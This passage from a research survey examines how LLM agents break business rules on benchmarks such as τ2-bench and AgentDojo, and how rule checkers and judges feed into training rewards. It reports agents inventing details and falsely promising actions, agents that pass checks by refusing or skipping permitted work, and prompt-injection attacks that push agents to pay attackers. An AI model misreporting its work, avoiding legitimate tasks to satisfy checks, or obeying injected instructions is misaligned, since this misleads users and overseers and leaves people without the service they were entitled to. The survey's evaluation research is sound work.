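| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68 | 16 | 76 | 46 | 3 |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40 | 9 | 78 | 18 | 2 |

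Between 27% and 78% of successes involved a policy violation. When only compliant successes counted, pass^4 fell to between 2% and 24%. In the shop, Mistral had a higher average success rate than Kimi but a lower rate of compliant success.

Compliance also varied from one attempt to the next. GPT-5 completed 87% of shop tasks compliantly in at least one of four attempts, but only 24% in all four. The other 63% of tasks were ones it could complete compliantly but did not every time.

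The gates cover more than domain rules. Of the errors found in successful airline runs, actions that broke a rule made up 35% for GPT-5, 30% for Kimi and 24% for Mistral. Many others were false statements, such as a misdescribed rule or an invented flight detail. GPT-5 sometimes promised to do something once the customer confirmed, then never made the tool call. The gates treat all these errors as equally serious.

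The judge was fairly reliable when it reported a violation. A comparison with the list of expected actions confirmed 90% of 238 reports of unnecessary or forbidden actions, and people confirmed 134 of 150 other reports. The researchers also read all 131 airline successes in which the judge found a violation and agreed with the judge on 124. Only two of the seven mistakes involved GPT-5, so correcting them could raise its compliant pass^4 on airline tasks from 18% to at most 22%.

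These checks did not measure how many violations the judge missed, so the true share could be higher. GPT-5 also judged its own conversations, which may have affected its score. A few conversations counted as successes only because the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could carry it out.

### Which violations lower pass^k

Hidden violations do not lower pass^k as benchmarks usually report it. If GPT-5 had avoided them all on the airline tasks, its compliant pass^4 would have risen from 18% to 44%, but its ordinary pass^4 would have stayed at 44%. Hidden violations therefore help explain why a company can't rely on the agent to follow its rules, but not why at least one attempt failed the benchmark's own check on the other 56% of tasks. Of the two kinds of violation, only visible ones can account for some of those failures.

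τ2-bench makes some violations visible by design. *PolicyGuide* (2026) divides its tasks into those where the agent must refuse and those where it must act, so an agent that grants a forbidden request will usually fail. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), violations of policy constraints made up 31% of failures on τ2-bench. This is close to the 25% of failed shop conversations in which Yao and colleagues found a wrong decision under the domain rules.

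Visible violations therefore cause a substantial minority of failures on these benchmarks. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of attempts at every task, and 31% of its failures come from such violations. If all those failed attempts succeeded, the success rate would rise to 86% and pass^8 from 17% to about 30%. The agent would still fail most tasks at least once in eight attempts.

The number of hidden violations found depends on which rules the evaluator checks. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) used a program to check changes to bookings on τ2-bench's airline tasks. The program found a violation in 10 of 189 successful attempts by agents in training, and in 17 of 98 by another model, Gemma 4 26B. These shares are lower than those in Cao and colleagues' study, partly because the program checked only what the agent did, not what it told the customer.

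### Training on a rule checker's decisions

Yu's program, called a gate, permits or denies each tool call based on a written policy. Companies normally use gates to block forbidden calls while an agent works. Yu instead replayed recorded attempts through the gate and used its decisions to choose training examples.

The main experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a tool returns. A hidden instruction might tell the agent to send money to the attacker. One banking rule forbids paying anyone the user has not named, unless that person already appears in the account history.

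Qwen3-8B made four attempts at each training task, with and without attacks. Training then had two stages:

1. Filtering. The model learned to imitate 158 attempts that succeeded without a denied call.
2. Preference training. The model learned from 113 pairs of attempts at the same task. One attempt in each pair had succeeded without a denied call. The other contained a denied call, and Yu cut it off just after that point. Training raised the probability of the compliant attempt relative to the other.

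The model did not generate new attempts as it learned, so this experiment is not online reinforcement learning. It tests whether the gate's decisions are useful for training, but not what would happen if they became part of a GRPO reward.

Yu also trained comparison models with the same preferred attempts but different rejected ones. The table shows results, in percentages, on new user tasks under attack with the gate switched off.

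| Training | Attempts with a violation | Successful attacks | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2 | 12.4 | 35.5 |
| Imitating all successes | 30.8 | 5.4 | 35.4 |
| Imitating compliant successes | 28.8 | 5.5 | 40.2 |
| Preferences, rejecting failures without a violation | 31.9 | 6.5 | 41.0 |
| Preferences, rejecting any failure | 20.2 | 1.2 | 45.1 |
| Preferences, rejecting successful attacks | 22.0 | 0.4 | 40.2 |
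| Preferences, rejecting attempts with a denied call | 10.3 | 0.5 | 39.9 |

Filtering by compliance added little to filtering by success, because most successful attempts were already compliant. The choice of rejected attempts mattered much more. The trained model committed violations in 31.9% of its attempts when none of the rejected attempts contained a violation, 20.2% when 55% of them did, and 10.3% when all of them did. Training only on banking and travel tasks also cut the model's violation rate on office tasks by about half, from 34.8% to 16.7%.

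Yu reports averages but no success rates over repeated attempts. If the average rates held over eight attempts, the trained model could avoid violations every time on 42% to 90% of tasks, depending on how the violations were spread among them. The range for the untrained model is 2% to 63%.

### Adding rule checks to the reward

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested rule checks in online reinforcement learning. A program examines each action, penalises the tokens of any action that breaks a rule, and gives credit for required steps, such as checking a precondition. The agent still receives the usual outcome reward. Penalising the specific action is more precise than SENTINEL's deduction for skipped authentication, which lowers the reward for the whole attempt.

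The method can also provide a training signal when every rollout has the same outcome. If eight rollouts all succeed but three break a rule, all eight get the same outcome reward, but only those three receive a penalty.

Agents trained only on outcomes solved simulated customer-service and system-administration tasks but broke a rule in nearly every attempt. The full method cut violations almost to zero and kept success high. The improvement did not come from the penalty alone, because the full method also included credits and scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour, and the penalty did not work reliably without them.

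In a test on command-line tasks, the method cut harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. Its success rate was about 10%, compared with 12% for outcome-only training, a difference within the variation between runs. Because both rates are so low, the test can't show whether the penalty would make a capable agent more reliable.

Li and Shi also built a task in which the agent had to request access before writing to a protected file. If it didn't, the tool reported success but wrote nothing. The model never requested access, so no reward could reinforce that step. Training succeeded after they added a single demonstration.

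In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-support agent with GRPO and a compliance gate. A judge gave each answer a score g for how well it followed the service rules, such as the rule against telling an invited customer what bonus their inviter would receive. The gate multiplied the reward by 0.4 + 0.6g, so a fully compliant answer kept its whole reward and one that scored 0 kept 40%.

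The gate reduced the share of text answers with an unsupported claim or a rule violation from 26.7% to 17.2%. The share of responses that addressed the customer's need barely changed, from 60.2% to 59.1%. The researchers later replaced the gate with a penalty for not addressing the customer's need and ten specific checks based on professional assessors' review of 674 answers. With the rest of the reward unchanged, the share of faulty answers fell from 12.3% to 8.1%, and the share that addressed the need rose from 60.5% to 70.5%.

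An agent trained by imitation still did better on that last measure, at 80.4%, but it gave faulty answers more often and answered fewer requests. In a live trial, the final agent closed 80.8% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 63.3% for the company's older scripted bot. The trial did not include an agent trained without the compliance checks, so it did not measure how much they contributed.

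Some hidden errors break no written rule. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 500 factual questions, where a web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems. They added an irrelevant label, such as a made-up web index number, to every factual question. The model learned to search when it saw the label. Adding the label to simple mathematics problems raised the search rate from 0.9% to 40.1%.

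An unnecessary search often leaves the final answer unchanged, so the outcome reward does little to discourage it. Yang and colleagues therefore used another language model to judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each call that wasn't. The search rate fell to 0.2% with or without the label. Accuracy on the labelled problems was 92.8%, compared with 83.0% without the penalty. The experiment was small and artificial, with one training run per condition, but it shows how a training reward can reduce an agent's sensitivity to irrelevant wording, which could otherwise make its behaviour vary between attempts.

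*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) based half of its GRPO reward on compliance, which a program measured by checking the order, number and arguments of tool calls. The other half depended equally on the final answer and on how closely the calls matched a reference solution. Accuracy on 360 artificial tasks rose from 13.4% to 57.2%, and the average compliance score rose from 0.56 to 0.78. It isn't clear how much of this came from the compliance reward, because there was no comparison run trained only on correct answers.

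More detailed rewards can also conflict with the outcome reward. Modecrua and colleagues gave agents a small reward for looking up useful information. Agents also made these lookups in failed attempts, where the penalty for failure could outweigh the small reward. Training then made the agents less likely to look up the information.

None of these studies compares pass^k with and without the additional reward, so they don't show whether reducing violations increases the number of tasks that agents complete in all k attempts.

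### Agents that comply by doing less

An agent can avoid most violations by refusing to act. In Li and Shi's experiments, training on penalties without an outcome reward reduced task success to zero in every run. Stoianov and colleagues' gate avoids this problem because it is a multiplier on the answer's reward, so a compliant answer with no other merit earns nothing.

Keeping successful attempts as the preferred examples did not fully prevent the problem in Yu's experiments. In the travel tasks, overall success fell from 33.3% to 16.7%. The agent stopped creating calendar events, which were necessary for both test tasks that required a change. In banking, permitted payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 attempts.

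Avoidance explained only part of the improvement. Yu also compared 41 matched situations in which the same kind of action was either permitted or forbidden. Training reduced forbidden actions from 56.1% to zero and increased permitted ones from 19.5% to 24.4%. But the agent never created calendar events or reserved hotels in these situations, even when allowed to.

Preference training made an agent stop changing bookings on τ2-bench's airline tasks. The agent made no changes in 60 conversations, yet passed 31.7% of them, because the correct result on some tasks is an unchanged booking. Before this training, the model had passed only 21.7%. An agent like this could have a high pass^k relative to its average success rate, since it would pass many of the same tasks every time and fail all those that require a change.

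Yu attributes the result to the choice of rejected attempts, many of which contained changes that the tasks required. To learn when an action is forbidden, an agent also needs training examples that show when it is permitted. Yu's travel results suggest that such examples may not be enough, because the agent stopped creating calendar events even though the recorded attempts included 25 legitimate examples of doing so.

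An agent can also satisfy a rule about evidence by refusing to answer. One of Elkoussy and Perez's checks requires every file name, identifier and number in an answer to appear in a tool result. A refusal contains none of these, so it passes. When they told models to answer only from evidence or refuse, the larger models improved on this check mostly by refusing.

### Faulty checks and rules that are hard to check

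An automatic checker can consistently enforce the wrong rule. In Yu's training data, the checker denied a call in 71 successful attempts, but in 26 of them it blocked an action the user had legitimately requested. Yu recommends replaying an untrained model's attempts before training begins, to find any required actions that the checker would deny.

A checker can also apply the right rule to the wrong event. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) describes a checker that used ID numbers to match tool calls in τ-bench records to their results. Most records reused these numbers, so the checker paired some completed actions with unrelated results. The researchers found the error when they independently wrote a second checker and compared the two.

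Language-model judges can assess statements that are hard to check with a fixed program, but their mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly reports a violation on 5% of attempts, an agent that always complies would have a measured compliant pass^8 of only 66%. Judges can also introduce new errors. In *Reinforced Agent*, a second model reviewed the agent's responses before they took effect. The share of failures due to policy violations fell from 31% to 18%, but the share due to unnecessary text rose by 17 percentage points.

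The judge also needs to link each violation to the right action. *CAST* (2026) has a language model judge one action at a time and instructs it not to report an earlier violation again when it judges the agent's next message. Without this instruction, training could penalise a harmless reply for an earlier mistake.

Some requirements are hard to turn into checks. Elkoussy and Perez's current rules do not cover privacy, timing or coordination between agents, and specialists would have to write the rules for each real use. Cao and colleagues' method needs a written policy to test agents against, but experienced staff may also follow unwritten norms, such as when to make an exception or pass a case to a colleague. Cao and colleagues suggest that a system could learn these norms from examples of expert work.
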